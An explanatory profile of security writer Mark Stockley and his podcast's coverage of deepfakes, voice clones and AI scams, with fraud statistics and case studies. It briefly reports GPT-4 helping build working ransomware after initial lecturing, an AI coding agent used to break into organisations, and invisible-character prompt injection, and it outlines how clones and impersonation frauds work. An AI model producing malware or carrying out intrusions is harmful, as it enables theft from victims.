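# Mark Stockley on deepfakes, voice cloning and AI-powered scams

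## Who Mark Stockley is and where he has spoken about AI fakes

Mark Stockley writes and speaks about computer security. He is a "cybersecurity evangelist" for Malwarebytes, which sells software that protects against malware and online fraud, and he presents *The AI Fix*, a comic podcast about artificial intelligence. In both roles he has covered deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. He has also covered voice clones, which are synthetic voices that are built from recordings of a real person and can speak any text, and the criminals who use such fakes to steal money.

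Stockley's career began before the word "deepfake" existed. MIT Sloan traces the word to a Reddit user of that name who, in late 2017, set up a forum for pornographic videos made with open-source face-swapping software. The term now also covers cloned voices and portraits of people who never existed.

### A security writer inside a security company

Stockley has spent about 20 years in computer security, according to Security Today's *How AI Changes Cybercrime Forever*, which announces a webinar scheduled for 21 January 2026. His biography there lists original research, many articles and hundreds of podcast episodes, videos and webinars. He works with the content team and the threat intelligence team, which follows what criminals are doing, at ThreatDown, the arm of Malwarebytes that sells to businesses. He is described as an "evangelist", the technology industry's word for someone a company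 pays to explain its field to outsiders, and SANS's *Mark Stockley*, a speaker profile from a security training organisation, introduces him in much the same terms. Neither biography suggests that he builds deepfake detectors.

His earliest dated views on generative AI and crime are about malware. In March 2023 he asked ChatGPT to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. ChatGPT responded with lectures before producing code, and the code was poor. Answers stopped halfway, features disappeared, and the programming language changed between replies. In ThreatDown's *ChatGPT happy to write ransomware, just really bad at it*, he concluded that criminals had no reason to use ChatGPT for this because they could already get finished ransomware elsewhere.

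He repeated the experiment on 30 November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch, and this time GPT-4 helped him put together basic working ransomware in minutes. TechTalks' *Can ChatGPT write malware?* (2023) reported the result. He was still scornful of the year's commentary, writing in ThreatDown's *Will ChatGPT write ransomware?* that the security press had spent months speculating that cybercrime had changed forever, "even though it didn't appear to have changed at all".

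Neither article is about deepfakes. No deepfake article under his byline has surfaced at Malwarebytes Labs (the company's news site), at ThreatDown or at Naked Security, a news site of the security company Sophos. The ransomware articles do show his method. He tried the tool himself, asked whether it would give criminals anything their existing methods didn't, and changed his verdict when the tool improved.

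The title of the January 2026 webinar, "How AI Changes Cybercrime Forever", is almost exactly the claim he had made fun of in 2023. AI had advanced a great deal in between, and a marketing department may well have chosen the title. The abstract was more restrained, describing attacks as becoming faster and more abundant rather than more sophisticated. His professional talks also cover fakes. ThreatDown's advertisement for another of his webinars, *Cybercrime in the Age of AI*, mentioned "multi-million dollar deepfake CEO fraud" and criminals who sell influence campaigns as a service.

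His employer, Malwarebytes, makes money from fear of the things he describes. In September 2026 its *New Browser Guard features add protection before and after you click* (2026) promoted a browser extension that checks websites for scams. The company also offered Scam Guard and a checker for scammers' phone numbers for free, alongside paid antivirus and identity theft protection. For businesses, the product list above ThreatDown's *Lunex Stealer adds a new delivery route* (2026) ranges from email security to managed detection, in which the company's staff monitor a customer's network. Malwarebytes has also commissioned or run a survey on AI scams, covering 1,500 adults in the US, the UK and the German-speaking countries, and warned in the press release of damage to "the building blocks of our society".

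Others in the industry have complained about this kind of marketing. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argued in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that vendors wrongly claim both that AI has only now brought attackers to "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He was writing about automated intrusion, not faked voices, but he describes the same incentive.

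Stockley's warnings may still be true, but a warning from one of his sales webinars needs support from somebody with nothing to sell. He seems somewhat more trustworthy when he plays a threat down, as he did in an article in March 2023. But in the same article he told readers to worry about ordinary ransomware instead, and he ended with a list of defences that included endpoint detection, managed detection and ransomware rollback, all of which ThreatDown sells. An advertisement below the article now promotes a company report on AI and cybercrime with the line "You have six months to prepare."

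### The AI Fix

Stockley's other platform, the podcast *The AI Fix*, began on 15 April 2024 with a 14-minute episode called "AI doesn't exist", in which Graham Cluley tried to persuade him of that claim, according to the podcast's episode list. Cluley is a security commentator who held senior posts at Sophos and McAfee and also presents the podcast *Smashing Security*, according to SANS's *Graham Cluley*. The two soon settled into a routine of joking about the week's AI news and then each telling the other a longer story. Most episodes in 2024 ran for 30 to 50 minutes.

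Stockley and Cluley tended to choose different stories. Stockley often explained how language models work or break, such as why they miscount the letters in "strawberry" or how an attacker can hide instructions to a chatbot in invisible characters. Cluley more often talked about scammers, with stories about bots that scam other bots and an AI grandmother that wastes fraudsters' time.

Cluley's last episode of *The AI Fix* was number 85, in late January 2026. In the weeks that followed, he listed only *Smashing Security* episodes on his own site. From episode 86 on, the show notes list Stockley as the only presenter, with a different guest each week. The first guest was David Ruiz, who hosts Malwarebytes' *Lock and Code*, so the podcast is not wholly separate from Stockley's day job. The notes also list Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a sponsor, and episode 96 included a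 conversation with the chief executive of Island, the software company that sponsored the episode.

The latest episode found as of early December 2026 is number 100, which Stockley released on 14 May 2026 with guest Corey Noles of the AI publication *The Neuron*. The episode is about the future of AI, and its notes include no farewell. It is unclear whether the show has ended or paused.

*The AI Fix* seems to have stopped covering deepfakes when Cluley left. The podcast's standing description still lists them as a topic, but the notes for episodes 86 to 90 and 95 to 100 list no story about deepfake fraud. On his own site, Cluley files five episodes of *The AI Fix* under "deepfake", dated between October 2024 and December 2025, and seven episodes of *Smashing Security*, two of them from May 2026.

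### What the material can show about his opinions

Stockley's public record on fakes consists of professional talks and articles, stories on the podcast, and tests that he and Cluley carried out on air. Articles under his name are the best evidence of his views, because he wrote them with care and for readers who would take what he said at face value. Webinar abstracts show his planned topic and perhaps his main claim, but they are weaker evidence because they are advertisements that he may not have written. Anonymous company posts, such as the Lunex Stealer analysis credited only to "ThreatDown Writer", are no use as evidence of his views.

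The podcast is harder to use. Its show notes list the stories the pair covered and often identify who told them. In the notes for episode 81, "Graham" discovers that deepfake teachers are marking homework, while "Mark" talks about AI agents that communicate without words. The deepfake story was therefore Cluley's, and quoting it as Stockley's view would be wrong. Other notes credit both men together. In June 2024 they "discover an unusual way to stop Joe Biden deepfakes", so it is unclear who brought the story or what either of them thought of it.

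Correctly attributing a story to Stockley establishes only what he talked about. A presenter may tell a story because it alarms him, because he doubts it, or because it is funny, and humour matters a lot on Stockley's show, *The AI Fix*. The notes for one episode, for example, call the hosts "meat avatar Cluley" and "meat avatar Stockley". A co-host's laughter doesn't show agreement either. Identifying Stockley's own judgements requires a recording or transcript with enough of the conversation to distinguish his jokes from his conclusions. The directory Podnews lists the show's feed as including transcripts.

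The on-air tests, including a game with a voice clone in 2025, are closer to direct evidence because listeners can hear what the hosts tried and how they reacted. Each test, though, involves one or two people, one piece of software and an audience that expects a trick. It can show what impressed Stockley, but not how often an unsuspecting person would fall for the same fake.

### How criminals make a fake and put it to use

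Voice cloning starts with a sample of the target's speech. The software's speaker encoder reduces the sample to numbers that capture what is distinctive about the voice. A second component uses those numbers and the user's typed text to predict a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies sound at each moment. A third, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audible speech. The developers have already trained the system on many hours of other people talking, so it needs to learn very little about the new speaker. Short samples are therefore enough to copy timbre and cadence, as the security vendor DefendEdge notes in its briefing *Deepfakes (Voice and Video)*. Instead of using typed text, some programs convert the criminal's voice into the target's as he speaks, which makes a live conversation possible.

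The classic face-swap video works on a similar principle. The user trains a neural network on many pictures of two people, an actor and the target. A shared encoder learns to compress each face into a description of pose, expression and lighting, and a separate decoder for each person learns to rebuild that person's face from the description. After training, the user feeds in a frame of the actor but uses the target's decoder, which produces the target's face with the actor's expression. The software blends this face into the frame, adjusts the colours and moves on to the next frame.

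Newer tools come mostly trained and need much less material; the security podcast Razorwire has discussed compromising images that people generate from a single photograph. The tools also require no special skill. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at the accountancy body ICAEW, made a fake of himself as an experiment and found it easy, according to ICAEW's *I deepfaked myself. It was terrifyingly easy* (2024).

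To profit from a convincing fake, a criminal needs a sample, software, a script and a way to reach the victim. Samples are plentiful for anyone who speaks in public, such as the US Secretary of State, whose case the journalist Sharon Goldman covered in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease of AI voice scams* (2025). The law firm Steptoe names social media videos and voicemail messages as sources of samples for private people. Raconteur reported that deepfake apps sell well on the dark web because they automate most of the work.

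The script is the oldest part of these scams. Steptoe describes a family-emergency call in which the criminal clones a relative's voice, rings the victim and asks for money immediately, for example for bail or a tow truck. The urgency matters as much as the voice, because it keeps the victim from checking. JPMorganChase's *AI is making social engineering easier than ever* (2026) describes the same use of trust and urgency in calls to company staff, where the caller may want access to internal systems instead of cash.

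In CEO fraud, the version of this crime aimed at companies, the criminal poses as a senior executive to get an employee to send money. In 2019 an executive at an energy subsidiary authorised a transfer of about $243,000 after a call in what seemed to be the voice of the parent company's chief, according to DefendEdge. Five years later an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent £20 million after a video call with fake versions of her finance chief and several colleagues.

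In an investment scam, the criminal sells a false investment, often with a faked celebrity endorsement. The fake can be an advertisement that thousands of people see, and it never has to respond to their questions. In a romance scam, the criminal feigns a love affair to get money, usually over weeks or months of messages, so a few faked pictures or a short clip at the right moment may be enough. People who make election fakes want to mislead or discourage voters, and the harm, if any, is much harder to measure than money lost in a bank transfer.

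## What his security work says AI changes about fraud

In his professional talks, Stockley says AI is making attacks "faster and more abundant rather than more sophisticated", in the words of the abstract for his January 2026 webcast. The abstract, published by Security Today, applies this to fraud as well as hacking, and says generative AI is "super-charging" social engineering, which means tricking people instead of machines. No recording or transcript of the webcast has surfaced, so the best guide to his reasoning is what he told journalists a year earlier.

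At that time he was talking about ransomware. In *Cybersecurity pros are preparing for a new adversary*, Vasquez (2025) quoted him warning that AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, could make "big game" attacks on large and wealthy organisations "an everyday norm". He argued that a shortage of skilled hackers had long held ransomware back, and that agents could end it. His employer made the same argument in ThreatDown's *The State of Malware 2025* (2025), which attributes the relatively low number of ransomware attacks each month to the human labour each one needs.

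The argument applies naturally to fraud, since someone has to talk to the victim and can only talk to one at a time. Stockley doesn't apply it to fraud in his quoted remarks, but the webcast abstract does, where it says the webcast will explain how criminals use AI to "automate fraud".

Malwarebytes and its business arm have often gone further than Stockley did. ThreatDown's press release *AI-Powered Cybercrime Surges as Hackers Embrace Generative and Autonomous AI* (2025) predicted attacks that would be more sophisticated as well as more frequent. Underhill (2026), in *AI Cybercrime Report Warns of Emerging AI-Powered Threats*, summarized a later company report as warning that AI was making attacks "faster, smarter, and more accessible". ThreatDown's 2025 guide to AI and cybercrime is the hardest to reconcile with Stockley's claim, because it describes AI as giving malware writers only incremental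 help but creating "entirely new possibilities" in social engineering. If that's right, his claim is weakest for crimes that use deepfakes and voice clones.

The volume argument applies more easily to the paid influence campaigns in his other webinar, which ThreatDown offers on demand. The company's 2025 guide describes Pravda, a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and whose propaganda then appeared in popular chatbots' answers. The propaganda could reach those answers even if no reader found any single article persuasive.

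### Why a less convincing call can earn more

A gang can scam more people with less persuasive calls if it makes enough of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gang's staff make 1,000 scam calls and 0.5% succeed, which gives 5 victims. The gang then replaces its staff with software that makes 10,000 calls. The software is less persuasive, so only 0.2% of its calls succeed, but that still gives 20 victims. With ten times as many calls, the gang gets more victims than before as long as the success rate stays above 0.05%, a tenth of what it was.

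Cheaper calls also make it profitable to rob people whom a human caller would have ignored. If a human call costs the gang $5 and one in 200 succeeds, the gang has to take more than $1,000 from each victim to make a profit. If an automated call costs 5 cents and one in 500 succeeds, that threshold falls to $25. (These numbers are invented too.)

There is some evidence that gangs are making this switch. Vijay Balasubramaniyan runs Pindrop, a security company whose staff had eavesdropped on a West African scam call centre for years. In 2024, AI-generated voices replaced the familiar voices of 12 employees, he said in *AI Makes It Next to Impossible to Detect Scams. Now What?*, an article from AARP, the American organisation for older people. His account covers only one call centre, and he has a commercial interest in the subject.

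The evidence on written scams is broader but harder to interpret. ThreatDown's guide cites a 1,265% rise in malicious phishing messages after ChatGPT's launch, a figure from the security company SlashNext. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish that AI wrote the messages. AARP also cites a 2025 Columbia University study that attributed half of all spam emails to AI tools. The study is better evidence that spammers have adopted AI, but it doesn't show that AI has increased the amount of spam.

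Counting victims also leaves out how much each one loses. If the 20 hypothetical victims lose $500 each, the gang makes $10,000. Criminals took about $25 million from Arup in a single fraud. To make that much from $500 losses, the gang would need 50,000 victims and, at a 0.2% success rate, 25 million calls.

### The Arup fraud and its successors

A video call in January 2024 fooled a finance worker at Arup into handing over £20 million (about $25 million). Everyone else on the call was a deepfake of a senior executive. ThreatDown's 2025 guide opens with the case, which has become the standard example of CEO fraud by video call.

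The case does not fit well with the claim that attacks are becoming more abundant rather than more sophisticated. The criminals chose one company and staged a meeting with several fake people to deceive one employee. ThreatDown itself concluded that generative AI "can create novel attack vectors". An employee who doubts an email from the boss might well ask for a video call, and seeing several colleagues on screen would once have been good evidence that the request was real.

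Stockley's claim is easier to defend if "sophisticated" describes the plan rather than the performance. *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) describes CEO fraud as essentially an evolution of business email compromise, in which criminals make the same kind of request by email. The boss needs a payment made at once, the deal is secret, and the employee finds it hard to refuse. None of this was new in 2024, but the performance is what overcomes the victim's doubts, so the Arup case still seems to count against the claim as the abstract words it.

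ThreatDown's *2026 State of Malware* (2026) lists Arup, the advertising group WPP and an unnamed cryptocurrency firm as evidence that impersonations can now succeed in live video calls. The WPP example is weak support because the headline ThreatDown cites mentions only that scammers "targeted" the company's boss.

A criminal case in New York is more informative. In November 2026 prosecutors announced the indictment of three men accused of stealing about $129 million by impersonating executives and lawyers. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the indictment describes the following steps:

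1. The men emailed a company's accounting department in the name of its chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction.
2. They arranged a phone or video call and used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice, and sometimes the face.
3. The fake chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm.
4. The lawyer, also an impostor, told the employee to wire large payments to bank accounts around the world.
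5. The group converted the money into cryptocurrency to hide where it came from.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a small group targeted thousands of companies with Arup-style impersonation in little more than a year and a half. That would support Stockley much better than the Arup case does, because it suggests that criminals had become able to repeat an elaborate fraud at scale.

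The scheme wasn't fully automated, though. The group could email many companies and save the deepfakes for employees who responded. One defendant allegedly played the lawyers himself, from a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The individual losses were also much larger than those in the invented example. Palmer lists $11.5 million from a British financial technology firm, $5.2 million from a pet food company, $4.8 million from a healthcare group and $2.7 million from a bank. Neither account gives the number of companies that paid, so the success rate is unknown.

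### His forecast about AI agents

In January 2025, Stockley published a forecast under his own name in Security Boulevard, titled *Beware the Rise of the Autonomous Cyber Attacker*. He wrote that mainstream tools such as ChatGPT still couldn't reason or do more than simple tasks for their operators, but that this was "about to change". He expected AI to break into networks autonomously, which he called a "near-term reality".

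In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in healthcare, defence, emergency services and local government. The agent searched for weak points, stole passwords, analysed the stolen data and drafted a ransom note for each victim. ThreatDown's 2026 report treats this case, which came within a year of the company's forecast, as the first sign that the forecast was coming true. In November 2025 Anthropic described a second operation, against 30 organisations, in which people intervened only to approve major steps or change priorities. Some security researchers doubted that account.

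Attacks by AI agents were still some way from being "an everyday norm" in 2025, however. ThreatDown's own data for that year show that human hackers working by hand still dominated attacks on businesses. Known ransomware attacks rose by 8% to a record high, but this was much smaller than the enormous increase Stockley thought agents might bring.

More recently, Arntz (2026) reported on the Malwarebytes site, in *Criminals are using ARTEX AI agents to speed up cyberattacks, FBI warns*, that attackers were abusing an AI tool made for security testing. In some cases they gained privileged (administrator-level) access within three hours. ThreatDown now predicts that AI will soon carry out a whole 20-hour attack on its own. The prediction appears on a page that asks readers for their contact details in return for the report.

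Marcus Hutchins's objection to talk of "machine speed" applies here too. In his MalwareTech article, he argues that criminals can rent malware, phishing kits and access to company networks for less than it would cost to build the same things with AI, and that people tend to carry out the most damaging attacks at least partly by hand. Stockley made a similar point in 2023, when he said that criminals didn't need ChatGPT's bad ransomware. But by 2025 he expected agents to take over the skilled manual work as well. Hutchins and Stockley disagree about this, and the cases that Anthropic reported, though few, support Stockley's view.

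All of this concerns hacking. The forecast for fraud comes from his employer, ThreatDown, which expected AI-driven operations to become the dominant form of social engineering during 2026. One case in the AARP article shows what that might look like. Ron O'Brien, a 65-year-old communications executive, applied for a job that didn't exist. He exchanged messages with what he took to be a chatbot, received a ten-page job description and then had a 30-minute phone interview with a voice he also believed was a bot. He listened for mistakes but heard none, and became suspicious only because the offer came within three days.

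If O'Brien was right about the bots, the trade-off in the invented example may already be out of date. The example assumes that automated calls are less persuasive, but a bot that can hold a faultless half-hour conversation would let criminals make many calls without that loss. That would make the phrase "rather than more sophisticated" hard to defend.

### Victim reports and official losses

The most direct evidence that AI-enabled scams are increasing is a study Microsoft published in December 2025. Researchers at its AI for Good Lab analysed 531,000 fraud reports to AARP's helpline and the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker. According to AARP's account of the study, scams that victims identified as AI-enabled, for example because of a realistic voice or video, increased 20-fold from 2023 to 2025.

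The figure's weakness is that it relies on victims to identify the use of AI. Some may never learn that the voice they trusted was cloned, and others may blame AI for a call from a good human mimic. Public awareness of deepfakes also grew over those two years, so some of the increase probably comes from people being readier to suspect AI. People who contact a helpline aren't a random sample of victims, either. A 20-fold rise is large enough that some real growth seems likely, but the true multiple could be quite different.

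The study also found that half of the scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 involved impostors. About 20,400 of those reports concerned fake businesses or government agencies, and only 700 concerned fake relatives. A criminal can use the same fake bank employee on everyone, but a clone of a grandchild's voice works on only one family. This pattern fits the volume argument, although the counts include scams that didn't use AI.

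The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Reported losses rose by 26% to $20.877 billion, according to PPC Land. Complaints therefore grew by about 17%, and the average reported loss per complaint grew by about 7%, to roughly $20,700.

The 2025 report was the first in which the FBI counted AI separately:

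| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |
| Complaints that refer to AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| AI's share | 2.2% | 4.3% |

The average AI complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average, but the difference may reflect the mix of crimes rather than AI making scams more lucrative. Investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That was only about 7% of the $8.6 billion that victims reported losing to investment scams overall. Business email compromise, the category closest to CEO fraud, cost victims another $3 billion, according to IC3, the FBI's complaint center.

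The FBI has the same problem as Microsoft, since it counts a complaint as AI-related only if the complaint mentions AI. The bureau acknowledged that its AI figures might be too low. It also described synthetic content as "increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. As the fakes improve, the FBI's count will miss more of them.

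### His employer's survey

Malwarebytes (2026) published much more alarming numbers in June. Half of the respondents to its survey had encountered some form of AI scam, and 85% said it was hard to tell a scam from the real thing, up from 66% a year earlier. The company surveyed 1,500 adults online from 1 to 17 March 2026 and weighted the answers to balance the sample. The findings are the company's, and its press release quotes its head of consumer business, Mark Beare, rather than Stockley.

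The 50% figure covers a lot of ground. Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026), the full report, lists these experiences from the previous 12 months beneath it:

- 24% had received a personalised scam message.
- 22% had been misled by AI-generated photos or product reviews.
- 19% said someone had used AI to manipulate their identity.
- 16% had received a voice-cloned call from someone they knew.

A misleading product review is very different from CEO fraud, and scammers can personalise a message without AI. The 16% figure would be remarkable if it were accurate, but respondents could not reliably know whether a voice was cloned. The company also presented its results loosely. In its press release, it reworded "hard to tell" as a headline claim that 85% of people "can't tell a scam from the real thing", and it said 13% of people had a family code word, while the full report gives 18%.

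The survey didn't measure losses, and exposure is a poor guide to them. Among Generation Z, the youngest adults surveyed, 67% reported encountering an AI scam, compared with 30% of baby boomers and older people. But Americans aged 60 and over lost the most to internet crime of all kinds, about $7.7 billion in 2025, according to FBI data reported by AARP.

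## Cases of fraud, hoaxes and election fakes discussed on The AI Fix

The stories on *The AI Fix* show that certain harms happen, and some show how a fake persuaded a particular person, which surveys and complaint totals don't. The stories can't show how common those harms are, especially because the hosts of a comedy show had good reason to pick the strangest story of the week.

Graham Cluley presented most of the fraud stories on *The AI Fix*. Judging by the show notes, nobody lost money to the fakes Stockley presented, which included talking imitations of two presidential candidates, a doctored concert crowd and a likeness of a dead man addressing his killer. The notes don't include the other host's replies and no transcripts of these episodes have surfaced, so Stockley's reactions to Cluley's stories are unknown.

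### The false Brad Pitt

In Cluley and Stockley's *The AI Fix #34*, released on 21 January 2025, Cluley described how a French woman lost €830,000 to a romance scammer posing as the actor Brad Pitt. Stockley's segment was about AI and jobs.

It is unclear how much the criminal relied on AI. One headline linked in the notes calls the impostor "AI Brad Pitt", but the episode summary describes the criminal as "someone who owns a copy of Photoshop", an image editor first sold in 1990. The description is a joke, but it is fair to ask which parts of such a fraud need AI.

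| The criminal's task | Without AI | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the victim for weeks or months | Type the messages, with a translator if necessary | Fluent French, and time for more victims |
| Send pictures of the actor | Edit existing photographs | New scenes in minutes |
| Speak to her or appear live | Find a good mimic for the voice; video is very hard | A cloned voice or a live face swap |
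| Give her a reason to pay | Invent a story | Little |

Only a live video appearance would have been very difficult to fake without AI, and Cluley's summary doesn't mention one. Pitt is one of the most photographed men in the world, so anyone with an image editor would have had plenty of pictures to work with. If the criminal sent only messages and still pictures, AI probably made the fraud easier but wasn't necessary for it.

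That would fit the volume argument in Stockley's webcast abstract, but one victim is not evidence of volume. The size of the loss is also weak evidence of the fake's quality, because a romance scammer can keep asking for money as long as the victim believes in the relationship.

### A daughter's voice in Florida

The fake mattered more in a case reported on the news site of Stockley's employer, Malwarebytes. *'Car crash victim' calls mother for help and $15K bail money* (2025), by Pieter Arntz, describes how Sharon Brightwell, a recently retired woman in Florida, answered the phone and heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing. The caller said she had been texting while driving and had seriously injured a pregnant woman, and that the police had taken her phone.

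A man claiming to be the daughter's lawyer then took over the call and asked for $15,000 in cash as bail. He told Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying that might harm her daughter's credit rating. She withdrew the money and put it in a box, which a driver collected.

The criminals called again and said that the unborn child had died, and that the family would not sue if Brightwell paid another $30,000. Her grandson was suspicious and rang her daughter's own number. The daughter was at work and knew nothing about any accident.

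The voice was the only proof of identity Brightwell had, and it convinced her completely. "I know my daughter's cry," she said. The scammers needed the fake voice only to cry and explain the accident. The supposed lawyer then did the negotiating, and they didn't need to clone a voice for him because Brightwell had never heard him before. The story about the police taking the phone also gave her a reason not to ring her daughter back.

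There is some doubt about whether the criminals used AI. The family believes the criminals copied the voice from videos on Facebook or other social media, but Arntz mentions no recording of the call and no arrest. A human mimic might also have fooled a frightened parent, since sobbing hides many differences between voices. A cloned voice is still plausible, and if the criminals used one, this fraud depended on AI more than the fake Brad Pitt scam did.

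### Frauds about AI

Investment scams dominate the AI-related losses recorded by the FBI, but the notes for the first 90 episodes of *The AI Fix* list no story about a fake celebrity selling an investment. The podcast is therefore a poor guide to what criminals mostly do.

The closest story is Cluley's from April 2025, about a financial technology founder whom prosecutors had charged with fraud. The founder had promoted a shopping app as AI when people in the Philippines were doing the work. If the charges are true, he deceived investors about AI without using a deepfake.

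In late 2025, the notes linked to an article about a smaller kind of fraud, in which people use image generators to fake expense reports. Someone who fakes a receipt doesn't need to impersonate anybody or win a victim's trust over several months. Cheap image tools probably make the most difference to this kind of cheating, because each fake is worth too little to justify much work.

### Political fakes

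The podcast's first election item, a June 2024 story about stopping Joe Biden deepfakes, was about a genuine recording. The notes link to a report that the US government had cited deepfakes as a reason not to release the recording of Biden's interview with Robert Hur, the special counsel who had investigated his handling of classified documents.

Withholding the recording would not keep Biden's voice from people who might clone it, because they could use his many public speeches. A better argument for secrecy is that once people know a real recording is public, they may mistake an altered copy for it. But officials could use that argument to withhold almost any recording of a public figure. Deepfakes can therefore do political damage even if nobody makes one, because the possibility of a fake gives officials an excuse to keep real evidence from the public.

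That summer, Cluley also told Stockley about a Russian propaganda video that used a deepfake of Tom Cruise against the Paris Olympics. A few weeks later, the show notes linked to a report that a Russian propaganda network was promoting an AI-manipulated video of Biden. Neither item attributes an opinion to Stockley.

The one election item that was clearly Stockley's was much lighter. On 22 October 2024, two weeks before the US presidential election, he asked an AI Donald Trump and an AI Kamala Harris how many Rs are in "strawberry". Seven weeks earlier he had explained on the show why the leading language models answered "two". He seems to have been more interested in whether the model behind the voices would make the same mistake than in how convincing the voices were.

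The notes link to the program as "Ask Trump and Harris Anything", so nobody was likely to mistake it for the real candidates. But copied audio doesn't include that name, and a listener who receives a short clip from a friend may not know it came from a toy.

In 2025, a Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia debated an AI version of his opponent. This case is harder to classify than the others. The headline in the notes quotes him as saying, "I had to force the issue." The podcast treated the debate as a farce in which the politician lost to "a dreadful AI deepfake".

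The candidate did not hide that the opponent was artificial, so this was not deception of the kind a forged confession would be. But he used the imitation to present a real person's side of an argument, which made it more than parody. People watching a debate expect to hear what each candidate thinks, not the exaggeration they would expect from a comedian. The imitation could misrepresent the real opponent even if every viewer knew that the face was fake.

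In April 2025 the hosts also covered a Chinese AI video that mocked Trump's tariffs by showing Americans working in sweatshops, and a month later an AI picture of Trump as pope, which Trump himself had posted. Both were meant to make a political point or a joke, not to convince anyone that the scene was real.

Stockley may also have presented a story about organised political manipulation. The notes for the episode of 6 May 2025 include the line "an AI becomes a crime boss" and a link to a report on "multi-client influence networks". The notes credit that week's other long story to Cluley, so this one was probably Stockley's. The topic also matches the paid influence campaigns in his professional webinar.

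None of these stories shows that a fake changed a vote. To establish that, a researcher would need to know who saw the fake, whether they believed it, and how they would have voted without it. The podcast also has no evidence from the US midterms of November 2026, because its latest known episode came out in May.

### False alarms

Some fakes cause trouble because people respond to them sensibly. In September 2025 Cluley and Stockley discussed AI hoaxers who had sent firefighters in Manila to a fire that didn't exist. Later that year, *The AI Fix #81* covered an AI-made photograph of a damaged bridge that led Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, to delay 32 trains. The notes don't name the presenter of either story.

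A railway controller can reasonably act on such a photograph without believing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the trains for an inspection costs £50,000 and letting one run onto a broken bridge would cost £50 million. The controller should stop the trains if the chance that the photograph is real exceeds 0.1%. Even a controller who is 99% sure it's fake should stop them, because a 1% chance of losing £50 million is an expected loss of £500,000, ten times the cost of the inspection.

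Firefighters have long faced much the same choice, because people have always been able to make hoax calls. AI lets the hoaxer add a picture, which may get a false report more attention than a caller's word would. These hoaxes harm the passengers and anyone who needs the fire engine for a real fire.

Pranksters also target private individuals. A few weeks after the Manila story, the hosts reported that Irish police were begging TikTok users to stop using AI to fake pictures of intruders in people's homes. A family member who is sent such a picture as a joke has good reason to call the police.

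Stockley's own stories of this sort are milder. In September 2025 he explained why the crowd in a video of a Will Smith concert included somebody who wasn't there and a man whose hands looked like feet. The episode's notes also link to a comparison of AI videos of Smith eating spaghetti in 2023 and 2025, a running joke about how quickly video generators improve. In early 2026, after Cluley had left, Stockley covered a story about nonexistent hot springs in a small Tasmanian town and offered the town tourism advice.

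### Chris Pelkey speaks to his killer

The most serious fake that Stockley is known to have presented was a video played in court, whose maker committed no crime. He discussed it in Cluley and Stockley's *The AI Fix #50*, released on 13 May 2025. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Chris Pelkey dead during a road-rage incident in Arizona in 2021, and a jury found him guilty of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played the video, in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed Horcasitas. "In another life we probably could have been friends," it told him, according to 404 Media's *I Loved That AI*.

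The video is a deepfake because it made Pelkey seem to say words he never said, and he could not consent to it. But nobody presented it as a real recording of him. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reported that, on appeal, the state and Pelkey's family argued that the video was clearly credited to his sister.

Wales wrote those words herself. She explained in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) that she had not forgiven Horcasitas and didn't want to tell the court that she had. But she could imagine her brother saying "I forgive him", and writing from his point of view came naturally to her. She knew him well and may have been right, but the video presented her opinion in his face and voice. If she had told the judge herself that Chris would have forgiven his killer, the judge would have heard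 it as his sister's opinion.

The judge, Todd Lang, said that he loved the video and felt it was "genuine", and he spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" of Horcasitas. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year longer than prosecutors had sought, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*.

It seems odd that a maximum sentence followed a message of forgiveness. The video may have made Pelkey so sympathetic that his death seemed a greater loss. Or it may have made little difference, because the judge had other reasons to be severe. Pelkey's family had asked for the maximum, and family and friends had sent nearly 50 letters, CBS News reported. Wales later pointed out that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once.

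Horcasitas appealed, and on 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals threw out the sentence but left the conviction in place. According to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), the court compared the video with photographs shown to the sentencing judge in *State v. Rose*, a 2007 case about the murder of a police officer. Those photographs, of the officer's children at his grave, came close to being unfairly prejudicial, but they showed something that had happened. The court wrote that the AI video "does not reflect actual events" and had made the sentencing "fundamentally unfair".

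The ruling matters beyond this case because, in the appeal court's view, the video affected an experienced judge even though everyone in the courtroom knew it was artificial. People often propose labelling deepfakes, which should help when viewers might mistake a fake for a recording. Labels help less when a fake influences viewers through their feelings, as this one did.

Wales makes a reasonable case for the video. She told Gault that no juror saw it and that she offered it only after the verdict, as part of her victim impact statement. She also compared it to photography, which American courts accepted only after about 15 years and several landmark cases. The comparison is weaker on the point that decided the appeal, because a photograph of a real event is at least tied to something that happened in front of the camera.

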